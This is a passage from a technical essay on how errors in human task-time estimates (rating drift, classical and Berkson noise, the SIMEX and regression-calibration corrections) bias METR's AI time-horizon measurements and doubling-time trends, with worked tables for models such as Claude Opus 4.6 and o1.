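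The example is only a guide to the shape of the bias, because METR's baseliners gave up much earlier than it assumes. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for the baseliners themselves, as they would for an AI, and got about 1.5 hours instead of the expected eight or so. They consider the figure artificially low, because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up. Quitting biases the average when people quit because they are slow, but not when their reasons are unrelated to speed, since those who remain are then still typical. The example also does not apply to most tasks above eight hours, which have estimated times and no successful baselines to average.

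ErnestScribbler's figures suggest that including the failed attempts raises the level of the horizons but has little effect on the trend. It raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if the weakest AI's horizon rose by 28% and the strongest AI's by 47%, the growth between them would increase by a factor of 1.47/1.28 = 1.15, or 0.2 doublings. That is 3% of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

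ErnestScribbler also describes a related bias that could not be confirmed or ruled out from the public data. METR tries to match baseliners to suitable tasks, so more skilled people may have been given the harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be shorter than a typical professional would need, γ would be below one, and horizons would be growing faster than METR reports. If the people on the longest tasks were twice as fast as those on the shortest, the effect would be 8% over the full range of task lengths and 15% over a hundredfold range, based on the table above.

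The local slope is only an approximation, and sometimes a rough one, because METR fits one smooth curve to tasks of every length. In one experiment, METR (2026) capped all task lengths at eight hours, because several of its tasks probably take at least that long but the higher values are uncertain. The cap leaves the local slope at one up to eight hours and makes it zero beyond. According to the local rule, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon should have dropped from 12 hours to eight, a cut of one third. Recent AIs lost only 10–15%, and some kept horizons of more than eight hours, longer than any task in the capped data, because their many successes on shorter tasks kept the fitted curve high. Older AIs lost less, so the cap narrowed the gap between older and recent AIs. But a 15% cut is only 0.23 doublings, which would lengthen the doubling time by about 3% over the 7.7 doublings between the first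 GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Nguyen and Fithian found the same averaging in the middle of the range. They replaced METR's straight-line relationship between log human time and difficulty for AIs with a flexible curve shared by all AIs. The curve is almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so tasks recorded at 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks recorded at 2 minutes. Timing errors are one possible explanation. If they were responsible, the local slope in this region would be very high, because tasks of nearly equal true length would have received very different recorded times.

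Whatever its cause, the flat region has little influence on METR's own horizons. Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI an ability score that does not rely on the human-time scale. After a linear rescaling, these scores reproduce METR's log horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). They attribute this to each score depending on the AI's results on all the tasks, which averages out a kink in one part of the scale. The horizons from their flexible curve follow the kink, and for some AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes they lie outside METR's 95% intervals. A more flexible fit follows the recorded times more closely, so it also passes on more of any local error in them.

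### SWE-bench Verified, where the error was large and the range narrow

The wide range of METR's tasks makes its doubling time less sensitive to systematic errors in human task times. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from open-source software, has a narrower range. Kwa and colleagues used its annotators' time ratings to calculate horizons for six AIs released between late 2023 and the end of 2024. These horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for AIs from 2024 on METR's own tasks.

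The ratings can account for the whole difference. They rise from 3.9 to 120 minutes while the baseliners' times rise from 32.9 to 131.6 minutes, which gives a γ of 2.47. Measured in the baseliners' times, the doubling time would be T₀ = 2.47 × 70 = 173 days. In the wide-range formula, the ratings drift by a factor of 7.7 while the true times differ by a factor of only four, so the error adds 2.9 doublings to a real difference of two. Over a 10,000-fold range, the same drift would have changed the doubling time by 22%.

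The power law that fits these two pairs of times can also be applied to each AI's horizon. All horizons in the table are in minutes.

| AI | METR's tasks | SWE-bench, as rated | SWE-bench, rescaled | Rescaled ÷ METR's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 | 0.83 | 18 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 20 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 39 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 18 | 5.9 | 39 | 2.1 |
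| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 | 17 | 60 | 2.1 |
| o1 | 39 | 51 | 93 | 2.4 |

With the original ratings, Claude 3 Opus has a much shorter horizon on SWE-bench than on METR's tasks, and o1 has a longer one. The ratio of the SWE-bench horizon to the METR horizon rises tenfold from the first AI to the last. After rescaling, the ratio stays between 2.1 and 4.3 and shows no clear trend. Rescaling therefore removes most of the apparent difference in growth and leaves mainly a difference in level, the kind a uniform factor produces.

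The six AIs' horizons also provide a check that doesn't use the baselines. Regressing their log SWE-bench horizons on their log horizons on METR's tasks gives a slope of 2.0, close to the ratio of the two doubling times. If the benchmarks differed only in timing, this slope should equal the 2.47 from the human times, apart from chance. The two figures are compatible, but only because the 2.47 is so uncertain.

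The correction is only illustrative because it rests on seven baselines of six problems. The four problems in the shortest band took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean has a standard error of a factor of 1.7, and shifting it by that factor in either direction gives corrected doubling times from 125 to 280 days. The band's 3.9-minute rating is also partly a convention, since it is the geometric mean of the band's upper limit of 15 minutes and a lower limit of about one minute. With a lower limit of five minutes, the rating would have been 8.7 minutes, and the geometric mean of the measured times would have been four times the rating instead of eight.

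Part of the gap is also not an error, because the annotators had in mind an engineer who already knew the code, while METR's baseliners had to find their way around it first. As a measure of how fast AIs are catching up with people who know a codebase, the 70-day doubling time may be more accurate than the 173-day one.

Getting oriented probably takes about as long on easy problems as on hard ones. If so, a fixed addition describes that time better than a power law does. Adding 29 minutes to every rating turns 3.9 minutes into 32.9, as observed, and 120 into 149, compared with the 132 that METR measured. The fit is tolerable, although the baseliner who finished in eight minutes obviously did not spend 29 getting oriented. But a fixed addition affects the trend very differently from a power law. Adding 29 minutes to each of the six horizons and refitting the trend gives a doubling time of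 more than 300 days.

The two corrections differ most for the weakest AIs. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 1106 have SWE-bench horizons of around one minute, well below the shortest rating, so their corrected horizons come from extrapolating the fitted curves. The power law turns Claude 3 Opus's 0.83 minutes into 18, and the fixed addition turns it into 30. Under both corrections, growth looks faster with the ratings than it would with the baseliners' measured times, but these data are not enough to determine how much faster. Timing more people on the middle band, rated at 30 minutes, would help a little, since Kwa and colleagues have no baselines there. The power law predicts that those problems take about 75 minutes, and the fixed addition predicts 59. That difference is so small compared with the usual spread between people that detecting it would take dozens of baselines.

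## What does random noise in human times do to the fitted curve?

Random noise in the human times flattens an AI's fitted success curve. If the noise is classical, it also pushes the 50% point away from the middle of the task suite. The fit then overestimates long horizons and underestimates short ones, which makes growth look faster than it is. This happens even if the noise averages zero at every task length.

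### The effect in a straight line

In the earlier example, half the tasks in the suite truly take two hours and half take eight. Suppose an AI succeeds on 80% of the two-hour tasks and 40% of the eight-hour ones. Its success rate falls by 40 percentage points over two doublings of task length, or 20 points per doubling.

Now classical error halves or doubles each recorded time with equal probability. The tasks recorded at one hour all really take two hours, so the AI succeeds on 80% of them. Those recorded at 16 hours all really take eight hours, and it succeeds on 40%. Those recorded at four hours are half two-hour tasks and half eight-hour tasks, so it succeeds on 60%. The success rate still falls by 40 points, but over four doublings of recorded time, so the slope is only 10 points per doubling.

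Statisticians call this flattening attenuation. In a straight-line regression, classical noise multiplies the slope by the reliability ratio

λ = V_τ/(V_τ + V_u)

where V_τ is the variance of the log true times and V_u is the variance of the noise. In the example both variances are one (in log base 2), so λ is one half and the slope halves.

The flattened line still passes through the average task, which here is four hours long with a success rate of 60%. The line fitted to true times reaches 50% at 5.7 hours, but the one fitted to recorded times reaches it at 8 hours. A weaker AI that succeeds on 60% of the two-hour tasks and 20% of the eight-hour ones has a true horizon of 2.8 hours and a measured horizon of 2 hours. The stronger AI's true horizon is therefore twice as long as the weaker one's, but its measured horizon is four times as long. If AIs took seven months to get from one to the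 other, the measured doubling time would be three and a half months instead of seven.

### From the line to the success curve

The logistic fit has the same problem. *Covariate Measurement Error in Logistic Regression* (Stefanski and Carroll, 1985) shows that logistic regression on noisy values is asymptotically biased, meaning that it converges on the wrong answer as the amount of data grows.

A simple formula for the bias exists if the log true times follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance V_τ, and the noise follows a bell curve with variance V_u for every task. The derivation replaces the logistic curve with a probit curve, which is built from Φ, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value:

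p = Φ(k(log h₀ − log τ)), where k = β₀/1.7

With this k, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point.

Consider all the tasks with the same recorded time t. Their log true times follow a bell curve with

mean μ + λ(log t − μ) and variance λ · V_u

The mean is closer to μ than log t is, because noise probably accounts for part of the length of a task recorded as unusually long. With λ = 0.8, tasks recorded at 16 times the typical length are truly about 9 times the typical length. In course notes on measurement error, Carroll and Ruppert (2002) use the same step to correct for noise. This method, called regression calibration, replaces each recorded value with an estimate of the true one.

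The AI's success rate at recorded time t is the average of the probit curve over these true times. Averaging a probit curve over a bell curve gives another probit curve:

p = Φ(k(log h₀ − μ − λ(log t − μ))/√(1 + k² · λ · V_u))

The success rate is 50% where the numerator is zero. Solving for log t gives the measured horizon:

log h = μ + (log h₀ − μ)/λ

Converting the slope back to the logistic scale gives

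β = λ · β₀/√(1 + λ · V_u · β₀²/2.9)

Noise thus flattens the curve in two ways. The factor λ stretches it, as in the straight-line case. The square root flattens it further because tasks with the same recorded time have different true lengths, which blurs the boundary between tasks the AI can do and those it can't. Only the stretching moves the 50% point.

The distances between AIs' log horizons all grow by a factor of 1/λ, so the doubling time shrinks:

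T = λ · T₀

Random noise affects the horizons in the same way as the power law from the previous section, with γ = 1/λ and with recorded and true times agreeing at the middle of the suite. But a power law in the records requires errors that differ systematically between long and short tasks, and random noise produces the same stretch without them.

### How strong is the effect on METR's tasks?

TH1.1 has 162 tasks of a minute or more. If their recorded times are spread evenly on a log scale from one minute to 30 hours, the middle of the range is 42 minutes. An even spread would put 29 of these tasks at eight hours or more. The actual number is 31, so the assumption is reasonable.

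The variance of an even spread is the square of its width divided by 12. The width here is ln(1,800) = 7.5, so the variance is 4.68. The noise variance depends on how METR got each time. If 41% of the tasks have estimates and the others have two successful baselines each, METR's noise figures give an average of about 0.63, and the estimates contribute seven tenths of that. The variance of the recorded times includes the noise, so

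λ = (4.68 − 0.63)/4.68 = 0.87

Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon of 12 hours is 17 times the middle of the range, which is 42 minutes. Raising 17 to the power λ, which rounds to 0.87, gives 11.6, and multiplying that by 42 minutes gives a true horizon of 8.2 hours. The measured horizon would be nearly 50% longer than the true one. The same noise would flatten a slope of 0.87 to 0.70.

This calculation uses a formula that assumes the true times follow a bell-shaped distribution, but these times are spread evenly. *Functional and Structural Methods with Mixed Measurement Error and Misclassification in Covariates* (2024) notes that the effect of measurement error generally depends on the variable's distribution as well as the kind of error. With an even spread, the effect is concentrated near the ends of the range. For every 90-minute task that noise causes to be recorded as 42 minutes, about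 one 20-minute task is also recorded as 42, so times recorded as 42 minutes are about right on average. At 12 hours, many shorter tasks can be recorded as too long but few longer ones can be recorded as too short, so tasks recorded as 12 hours are actually shorter on average.

The table compares the two approaches. The last column shows the average true length of tasks whose recorded time equals the measured horizon. The calculation assumes that true times are evenly spread between one minute and 30 hours, with none outside that range. It also assumes that recorded times have the noise of two baselines for short tasks and the noise of an estimate for long ones.

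| AI | Measured horizon | True horizon, bell-curve formula | True horizon, even spread with sharp ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 4.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| (middle of the range) | 42 minutes | 42 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 4.1 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 8.2 hours | 8.4 hours |

The approaches give similar results for Opus 4.6 but not for earlier AIs. The even spread seems closer to the truth, because METR's SIMEX analysis also found little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. With λ = 0.87 over the whole range, the doubling time of 131 days measured on TH1.1 since 2023 would correspond to a true doubling time of 151 days. If the noise acts mainly near the ends, the crude calculation from GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 implies about 135 days.

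Neither column is exact, because METR fits a single curve to the whole range of task lengths. Adding longer tasks, as METR did in TH2, moves the upper end of the range further from any given horizon. That distance helps protect the horizon from noise in the human times, but most of the protection disappears if the added tasks have estimated times, which are the noisiest kind, or if AIs' horizons rise as fast as the upper end of the range.

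### What the very short tasks protect

The SWAA tasks, which take only seconds, make the range of the suite much wider. An even spread from one second to 30 hours has a variance of 11.2. With an average noise variance of 0.63, λ would be 0.94. But METR timed the SWAA tasks more precisely and treated them as noise-free in its March 2026 analysis. Treating them as noise-free lowers the average noise variance to 0.45 and raises λ to 0.96.

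A value near 0.95 describes the long trend well, but not individual horizons. GPT-2's horizon is two seconds, and its success rate drops mostly within the SWAA range, where the times are precise. Noise in the times of multi-hour tasks barely affects its curve, because GPT-2 fails those tasks whatever their recorded times. Taken literally, though, the value would mean that noise shortens GPT-2's horizon as well as lengthening that of Opus 4.6.

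Frontier AIs succeed on nearly all the short tasks, so these tasks add little information about where success falls to 50%. METR found that dropping the SWAA tasks changed time horizons by less than 10%. The relevant λ for an AI like Opus 4.6 is therefore closer to 0.87, the value for the longer tasks.

The distortion is therefore concentrated at the newest end of the trend. If GPT-2's horizon of two seconds is right but Opus 4.6's is really 8.2 hours instead of 12, the true growth between them is 13.9 doublings instead of 14.4. A doubling time calculated from those two AIs would be only about 4% too short. Over a short recent period, the same error of half a doubling would be a larger share of the growth and could look like a speed-up.

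### Why 80% horizons come out too short

Random noise in human times lowers the 80% horizon even when it doesn't change the 50% horizon. Suppose an AI has a slope of 0.87 and a true 80% horizon of one hour, and that half the tasks recorded at one hour really take 20 minutes and the other half take three hours. The AI succeeds on 91% of the 20-minute tasks and 61% of the three-hour tasks, so it averages 76% instead of 80%. It gains 11 points on the shorter tasks but loses 19 on the longer ones, because a high success rate has less room to rise than to fall.

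If tasks at all lengths have the same scatter, the AI's success rate falls to 80% at a recorded time of 44 minutes, which makes its 80% horizon 27% too short. The 50% horizon stays at 4.9 hours because the effects of overestimated and underestimated times cancel there. METR also expects noise to lower 80% horizons, because they are more sensitive to long tasks recorded as short than to short tasks recorded as long.

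Mistimed tasks can also lower an AI's 80% horizon because of how the curve is fitted. METR (2026) explains in a January note that a logistic curve with two parameters can't fit the top and the bottom of an AI's record separately, so better results on tasks where the AI usually fails can lower its 80% horizon. Suppose METR records a one-hour task at ten hours, and an AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds on it. The success makes the curve shallower, so the 80% horizon can fall even though nothing has changed in the range where the AI is reliable.

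For the best AIs, one of the two effects of classical noise raises the 80% horizon and the other lowers it. In the next table, which uses the bell-curve formula with λ = 0.87, the noise flattens the slope from 0.87 to 0.70.

| | True 50% | Measured 50% | True 80% | Measured 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the middle of the range | 42 minutes | 42 minutes | 8.6 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| AI near the top | 8.2 hours | 12 hours | 100 minutes | 101 minutes |

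Noise shortens the 80% horizon of the AI in the middle by almost a third. For the AI near the top, the flatter slope alone would shorten the 80% horizon by the same proportion, but METR calculates it from a 50% horizon that is too long, so the two errors cancel almost exactly. For both AIs, the 80% horizon comes out at about one seventh of the 50% horizon, when it should be one fifth. Noise may therefore explain part of the large gap between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons, though the model's failures on very easy tasks also flatten its curve.

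### Berkson error blurs without stretching

The example with 20-minute and three-hour tasks was a case of Berkson error, because the true times scattered evenly around the recorded one. Berkson error leaves out the stretching that classical error causes. If the scatter has variance V_v at every length, averaging the success curve over it gives

h = h₀ and β = β₀/√(1 + V_v · β₀²/2.9)

Random noise in human times flattens the fitted curve but leaves the 50% horizon and the doubling time correct. With a scatter of 1.05, the size METR found for its estimates, a slope of 0.87 falls to 0.77. For an AI with a 50% horizon of eight hours, the flatter curve would give an 80% horizon of 79 minutes instead of 98.

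Classical error can be understood as a stretch of the recorded times plus Berkson error. Regression calibration removes the stretch by replacing each recorded time with its expected true value. The remaining error is Berkson error, which is unrelated to the new value. The 50% horizon is then right, but the curve is still too shallow.

The 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 therefore overstates the true horizon by an amount that depends on the kind of error in the researchers' estimates. If the error is classical, as METR assumed, the bell-curve formula gives a true horizon of 8.2 hours. If it is pure Berkson error, only the noise in the baselines stretches the scale, so the classical noise variance falls from 0.63 to 0.18, λ rises to 0.96, and the true horizon is about 10.8 hours. The estimates probably contain both kinds of error, which would put the true horizon between 8.2 and 10.8 hours.

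Berkson error can still move the 50% point a little if the scatter is much larger for long tasks than for short ones. The success curve is then steeper for short tasks than for long ones, and a symmetrical logistic curve can't match both sides. The formula also covers other causes of scatter. Nguyen and Fithian's most detailed model calculates success rates by averaging a logistic curve over a bell-shaped spread of task difficulties, which blurs the curve in the same way as a spread of true times.

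### METR's accidental flattening

METR flattened its own curves by mistake until March 2026, which shows what a shallower slope does when the human times stay the same. Its software did not simply look for the h and β that made the results most probable. It maximised

C · Σ w(S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)) − β²

for each AI, with C set to 10. The last term is a penalty on steep slopes. Such penalties, known as regularisation, are common in machine learning, where they keep a model from fitting its data too closely. Here there was no good reason to pull the slopes towards zero. METR has since raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

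The penalty on β raised the 50% horizons of strong AIs, lowered those of weak ones and had less effect in between. It generally lowered the 80% horizons of all of them. Classical noise produces the same pattern, which follows from a property of logistic regression. With or without the penalty, the best-fit curve predicts as many successes over the whole suite as were observed, with each task counted by its weight.

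For an AI that succeeds on most of the suite, a shallower curve lowers the predicted success rate on the many tasks below its horizon. To bring the predicted total back up, the curve must shift towards longer tasks, which raises the 50% horizon. For a weak AI, a shallower curve predicts too many successes on long tasks, so it must shift towards shorter tasks, which lowers the horizon.

The following figures assume that tasks are spread evenly in log time from one second to 30 hours, that the slope falls from 0.87 to 0.70, and that the total number of successes stays the same.

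| 50% horizon before | 50% horizon after | 80% horizon before | 80% horizon after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 5.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 67 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 8 hours | 10.1 hours | 98 minutes | 83 minutes |

The horizons at the two ends move apart by 0.8 doublings. They were originally 13.8 doublings apart, so the doubling time comes out about 5% too short. Timing noise that flattened the curves by a similar amount would be much harder to notice than the penalty, which METR could find by reading its code.

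Berkson error also flattens curves, but it doesn't move the 50% point. With Berkson error, the AI's success rate falls more slowly with recorded time, so a shallower curve fits the data without shifting. The penalty made the curve shallower than the one that best fit the data.

### Why a shared slope helps

Fitting a single slope for all AIs makes the frontier horizons less sensitive to noise. When each AI has its own slope, a frontier AI's slope depends heavily on the longest tasks, because most of its failures are on those tasks, and they also have the noisiest human times. A shared slope is fitted to every AI, including those whose success rates fall over shorter tasks with less noisy human times.

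Once the slope is set, an AI's fitted horizon is the value that makes the predicted number of successes match the observed number. Timing errors can change only the predicted number, because the curve predicts successes from the recorded task times, and errors in those times don't affect how many tasks the AI completed.

Suppose an AI's true horizon is eight hours, tasks are spread as in the last table, and recorded times have classical noise of 1.05, the figure for estimates. If the slope is fixed at its true value of 0.87, the measured horizon is 9.0 hours, which is 13% too high. If the slope is fitted separately for this AI and the noise flattens it to 0.70, the measured horizon is 11.3 hours, which is 42% too high. In METR's SIMEX analysis, too, noise had much less effect on Opus 4.6's horizon when all AIs shared a slope.

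Sharing a slope across AIs helps on METR's tasks because the noise is concentrated among the longest ones. If the assumptions behind the bell-curve formula held exactly, sharing wouldn't help, because all AIs with the same true slope would get the same flattened slope, and the shared slope would match it. The benefit also depends on AIs having similar slopes. If a new AI's success fell much more slowly with task length than that of earlier AIs, a shared slope would give the wrong horizon for it.

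### The bias and the luck of the draw

All the effects so far are averages over many possible sets of errors in METR's baselines and estimates. METR's data contain only one such set, in which six-hour tasks may by chance be recorded as too long overall and one-hour tasks as too short, or the reverse.

When the slope is fixed and the errors are small, the effect of a particular set on an AI's horizon is a weighted average of the errors in log human time:

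error in log h ≈ Σ w · p(1 − p) · u/Σ w · p(1 − p)

Here u is the error for a task, w is the task's weight in the fit and p is the AI's chance of success on it. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at the horizon, where it is one quarter. With a slope of 0.87, it falls to 42% of that value for tasks ten times longer or shorter than the horizon, and to 7% for tasks a hundred times longer or shorter. Each horizon therefore depends on an average of the errors over a wide range of task lengths.

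Random errors in human times shift the horizons of two AIs with similar horizons by almost the same percentage, because METR uses the same human times for both. If the times for tasks near their horizons are 10% too long, both horizons are about 10% too long and the ratio between them hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues made a similar argument about which tasks happen to be in the suite. AIs with very different horizons are affected by fewer of the same errors, so random errors can change the measured growth between them.

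A rough calculation suggests that this effect is small. For an AI with a horizon well inside the range, the weighted average is about as precise as a plain average over 100 tasks. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8 per task, the chance error in the log horizon has a standard deviation of 0.08, or about 8% of the horizon. Even if the errors for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were independent, the distance between their horizons would have a standard deviation of only 0.16 doublings, which is 2.5% of the 6.5 doublings between them.

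The calculation weights all tasks equally and treats their errors as independent. If similar tasks have similar errors, perhaps because one person estimated the times for a whole family of tasks, fewer errors cancel and the effect of chance is larger. Frontier AIs' curves are also more sensitive to errors when each is fitted with its own slope, since errors in the times of a few long tasks can change both the height and the steepness of the curve.

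ErnestScribbler found that the confidence intervals of the horizons widen by 14% when they include the uncertainty in human times. If timing errors are independent of the other sources of uncertainty and both are roughly bell-shaped on the log scale, timing errors alone produce a spread about 55% as large as all the other sources together (√(1.14² − 1) = 0.55). The squares of independent spreads add, so even a fairly large timing error widens the total interval only modestly.

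More tasks would reduce the chance error but not the bias, because λ depends on the noise in each task's time and the spread of the tasks, not on how many there are. More baselines would reduce both the chance error and the bias. If METR replaced every estimate on the longer TH1.1 tasks with two successful baselines, the average noise variance would fall from 0.63 to 0.30 and λ would rise from 0.87 to 0.93.

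## Can the effect of noise be removed?

Researchers can estimate how far noise shifts a horizon on average and subtract that shift, but they can't recover a task's true time from a noisy record. METR did this in its March 2026 note using SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). The correction lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though with a very wide margin of error.

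### Adding noise in order to subtract it

*Simulation-Extrapolation Estimation in Parametric Measurement Error Models* (Cook and Stefanski, 1994) introduced SIMEX, a method that adds noise to the data in controlled steps and tracks how the result changes. If the recorded times already contain noise with variance V_u, adding more with variance q · V_u brings the total to (1 + q) · V_u, so q = 1 doubles the noise variance. At q = −1 the total would be zero. The analyst can't simulate that case, so they fit a curve to the results for positive q and extend it back to −1.

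*Simulation-Extrapolation* (Stefanski and Cook, 1993) gives an example in which the method works perfectly. Restated for baselines, suppose a task has a true time of 60 minutes and single baselines scatter around it with METR's standard deviation of 0.78. The average of many such baselines is 81 minutes, because a few very slow people pull it up. Adding the same amount of noise again to every baseline raises the average to 110 minutes. Each addition of noise multiplies the average by 1.36, so dividing 81 by 1.36 removes the effect of the original noise and gives 60 minutes.

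For the time horizons, METR used the noise levels it had measured for baselines and estimates, with none for the SWAA tasks. For each value of q it made 200 copies of the data, multiplying the human times in each copy by random factors with q times the original noise variance. The AIs' successes and failures stayed as they were. METR then refitted the success curve to every copy and described the drift of the horizon with

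h(q)/h(0) = e^(r · q)

Here h(0) is the horizon from the recorded times, and r, the rate of drift, is the only parameter to estimate. Setting q = −1 gives the corrected horizon, h(0) · e^(−r). For Opus 4.6, the published correction implies r = 0.45, so each dose of noise multiplies the horizon by about 1.57.

The bell-curve formula from the previous section supports the exponential form. With added noise, it becomes

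log h(q) = log h₀ + (1 + q)(log h₀ − μ) · V_u/V_τ

The logarithm of the horizon increases linearly with q and equals its true value at q = −1. The slope is proportional to the distance between the horizon and the middle of the task suite, so the correction matters most for the strongest AIs.

### The corrected horizons of Claude Opus 4.6

METR combined the correction with several ways of drawing the success curve. One caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Another uses a Weibull curve, which comes from survival analysis. A third, LOESS, joins many local straight-line fits without assuming an overall shape. METR also repeated all of these analyses without the 34 tasks whose instructions are public.

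| Curve | 50% horizon, all tasks | 80% horizon, all tasks | 50% horizon, private tasks | 80% horizon, private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 7h 38m (−36%) | 1h 16m (+9%) | 5h 20m (−26%) | 1h 1m (+19%) |
| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 7h 4m (−37%) | 1h 25m (+11%) | 5h 9m (−26%) | 1h 11m (+22%) |
| Logistic, shared slope | 7h 51m (−6%) | 1h 30m (−6%) | 5h 36m (−3%) | 1h 3m (−3%) |
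| Weibull | 6h 49m (−39%) | 1h 14m (+9%) | 5h 13m (−30%) | 1h 7m (+20%) |
| LOESS | no result | 1h 23m (+23%) | no result | 1h 7m (+22%) |

The curves give more similar horizons after the correction. Calculated from the percentages, the four uncorrected 50% horizons on all tasks ranged from about 8.4 to 12 hours, a factor of 1.4. The corrected ones range from 6h 49m to 7h 51m, a factor of 1.15. So the curves seem to disagree partly because they differ in sensitivity to noise. The closer agreement isn't evidence that METR has the right noise level, because every row uses the same assumed level.

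The shared-slope fit needs hardly any correction. Its horizon is about 8.4 hours before SIMEX, close to what the other curves give after it. It also predicted results on held-out task families more accurately than separate slopes did, on 11 of the 12 measures Nguyen and Fithian used. An analyst who distrusts SIMEX can get most of the same reduction by sharing the slope, without assuming a size for the noise.

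The choice of tasks matters about as much as the noise. Leaving out the public tasks lowers the uncorrected horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7h 11m, mainly because the model did so well on the five RE-Bench tasks. The noise correction then lowers it by another 26%. This correction is smaller than the one with the public tasks included, which fits the formula because a shorter horizon is closer to the middle of the suite. With the same λ (0.87) and midpoint (42 minutes), the bell-curve formula gives a correction of 27% at 7h 11m and 32% at 12 hours.

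For AIs released before Opus 4.5, METR found no substantial effect on the 50% horizon. All the 80% horizons were too short. METR roughly estimates that they should be 20% longer, but has difficulty ruling out anything from 0% to 50%.

Some LOESS results are missing because the suite has little data on its longest tasks. In some of the noisier copies, the fitted success rate of Opus 4.6 never fell to 50%, so there was no horizon to record.

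### Capping the longest tasks at eight hours

The eight-hour cap on human times described earlier is a simpler check that needs no model of the noise. It lowered recent AIs' 50% horizons by only 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours. METR concludes from this that the long horizons are not due to gross overestimates of how long the longest tasks take humans. If the horizon of Opus 4.6 had depended on a few tasks wrongly recorded at 20 or 30 hours, the cap should have lowered it much more.

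But the cap does not correct errors below eight hours. METR gives the example of a task that takes two hours but is estimated at six. Given the error METR measured for estimates, at least one in ten tasks estimated at six hours should actually take less than about 1.6 hours. The cap only partly corrects the time for a three-hour task recorded at 20 hours, which it lowers to eight.

The cap also makes some task times wrong, since some tasks recorded at 20 hours presumably do take 20 hours. Shortening any long task's time tends to lower the fitted horizons, even if the original time was correct. The true correction could therefore be smaller or larger than 10–15%. This result is good evidence against one particular explanation of the 12-hour figure, but weak evidence about noise in general.

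### How far to trust the extrapolation

When METR added as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the effect on the horizon of Opus 4.6 varied widely across the 200 copies of the data, with a 95% range from no change to an increase of 150%. METR's actual records contain one such draw of errors, and nobody knows how much it changed the estimated horizon. The true horizon is 12 hours if the errors had no effect, and 4.8 hours if they multiplied the estimate by 2.5. These two cases match the ends of the 0% to 60% reduction that METR says it cannot rule out.

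More copies would not narrow this range, because the average over 200 copies is already accurate to about 2%, judging by their spread. The remaining uncertainty comes from the particular errors that happen to be in METR's baselines and estimates, and SIMEX removes only the average effect of such errors.

Even the average effect is reliable only if the assumptions hold. Stefanski and Cook stress that their perfect example depends on knowing the noise variance, finding the exact form of the drift and having normally distributed data. Normality is probably the least concerning of these assumptions for METR, since a lognormal distribution fitted the baselines reasonably well. *Nonparametric simulation extrapolation for measurement error models* (2021) describes a version of SIMEX that doesn't assume normality.

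The noise variance matters more. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the correction is proportional to the assumed variance. If the true variance is half of what METR assumed, the corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 is 9.6 hours instead of 7.6. If the true variance is 50% larger than METR assumed, the horizon is 6.1 hours.

If the assumed form of the drift is wrong, the correction could be too large or too small. Stefanski and Cook found that quadratic curves, a common choice, tend to correct too little. The straight-line example from the previous section shows why. The true slope there was 20 points per doubling, and noise cut it to 10. A second dose of noise cuts it to 6.7 and a third to 5. A quadratic through these three values gives 15 at q = −1, the noise-free case, which restores only half of the lost slope.

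METR's exponential extrapolation could overcorrect. It is exact if log task lengths follow a bell curve, but METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly and stop at 30 hours. Under those conditions, the previous section's calculation turned a true horizon of 8.4 hours into a measured one of 12. Doubling the noise variance raises the measured horizon to 24 hours, so SIMEX would halve the original 12 hours to 6, which is below the true 8.4. The added noise inflates the horizon more than the original noise did because the measured horizon is already closer to the 30-hour limit. In METR's real data, the corresponding increase was a factor of 1.57 rather than 2, so any overcorrection is probably smaller.

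SIMEX also assumes that the error is classical. If the researchers' estimates are cautious best guesses with Berkson error, the error doesn't stretch the scale, and SIMEX corrects for a bias that isn't there. In the pure Berkson case, the true horizon of Opus 4.6 would be about 10.8 hours (see the previous section). Running SIMEX can't show which kind of error the data contain, because it adds classical noise either way.

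A common way to account for uncertain inputs makes the bias worse. An analyst might redraw each human time from a bell curve centred on its recorded value, refit the horizons many times and report the average. This is the same as SIMEX with q = 1. It shows how much the results might vary, but for Opus 4.6 they would centre on about 19 hours, further from the truth than the original estimate of 12.

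### Replacing each time with its expected true value

Regression calibration corrects the human times before the curve is fitted. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (2022) cites a review that found it to be the most common correction for measurement error in studies of exposure and health. For METR's tasks, it would use the formula from the previous section to pull each recorded time towards the middle of the range, with a λ that depends on where the time came from. Given the spread of the longer TH1.1 tasks and METR's noise levels, λ is 0.79 for an estimate, 0.87 for one baseline, 0.93 for two and 0.96 for four. *Generalizations to Corrections for the Effects of Measurement Error* (2021) shows that regression calibration and SIMEX extend easily to measurements of unequal quality like these.

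The table gives the corrected times under the bell-curve assumption, with the middle of the range at 42 minutes.

| Recorded time | Estimate | 1 baseline | 2 baselines | 4 baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 7.9 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 5.8 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| 1 hour | 56 minutes | 57 minutes | 59 minutes | 59 minutes |
| 8 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.8 hours | 6.7 hours | 7.3 hours |
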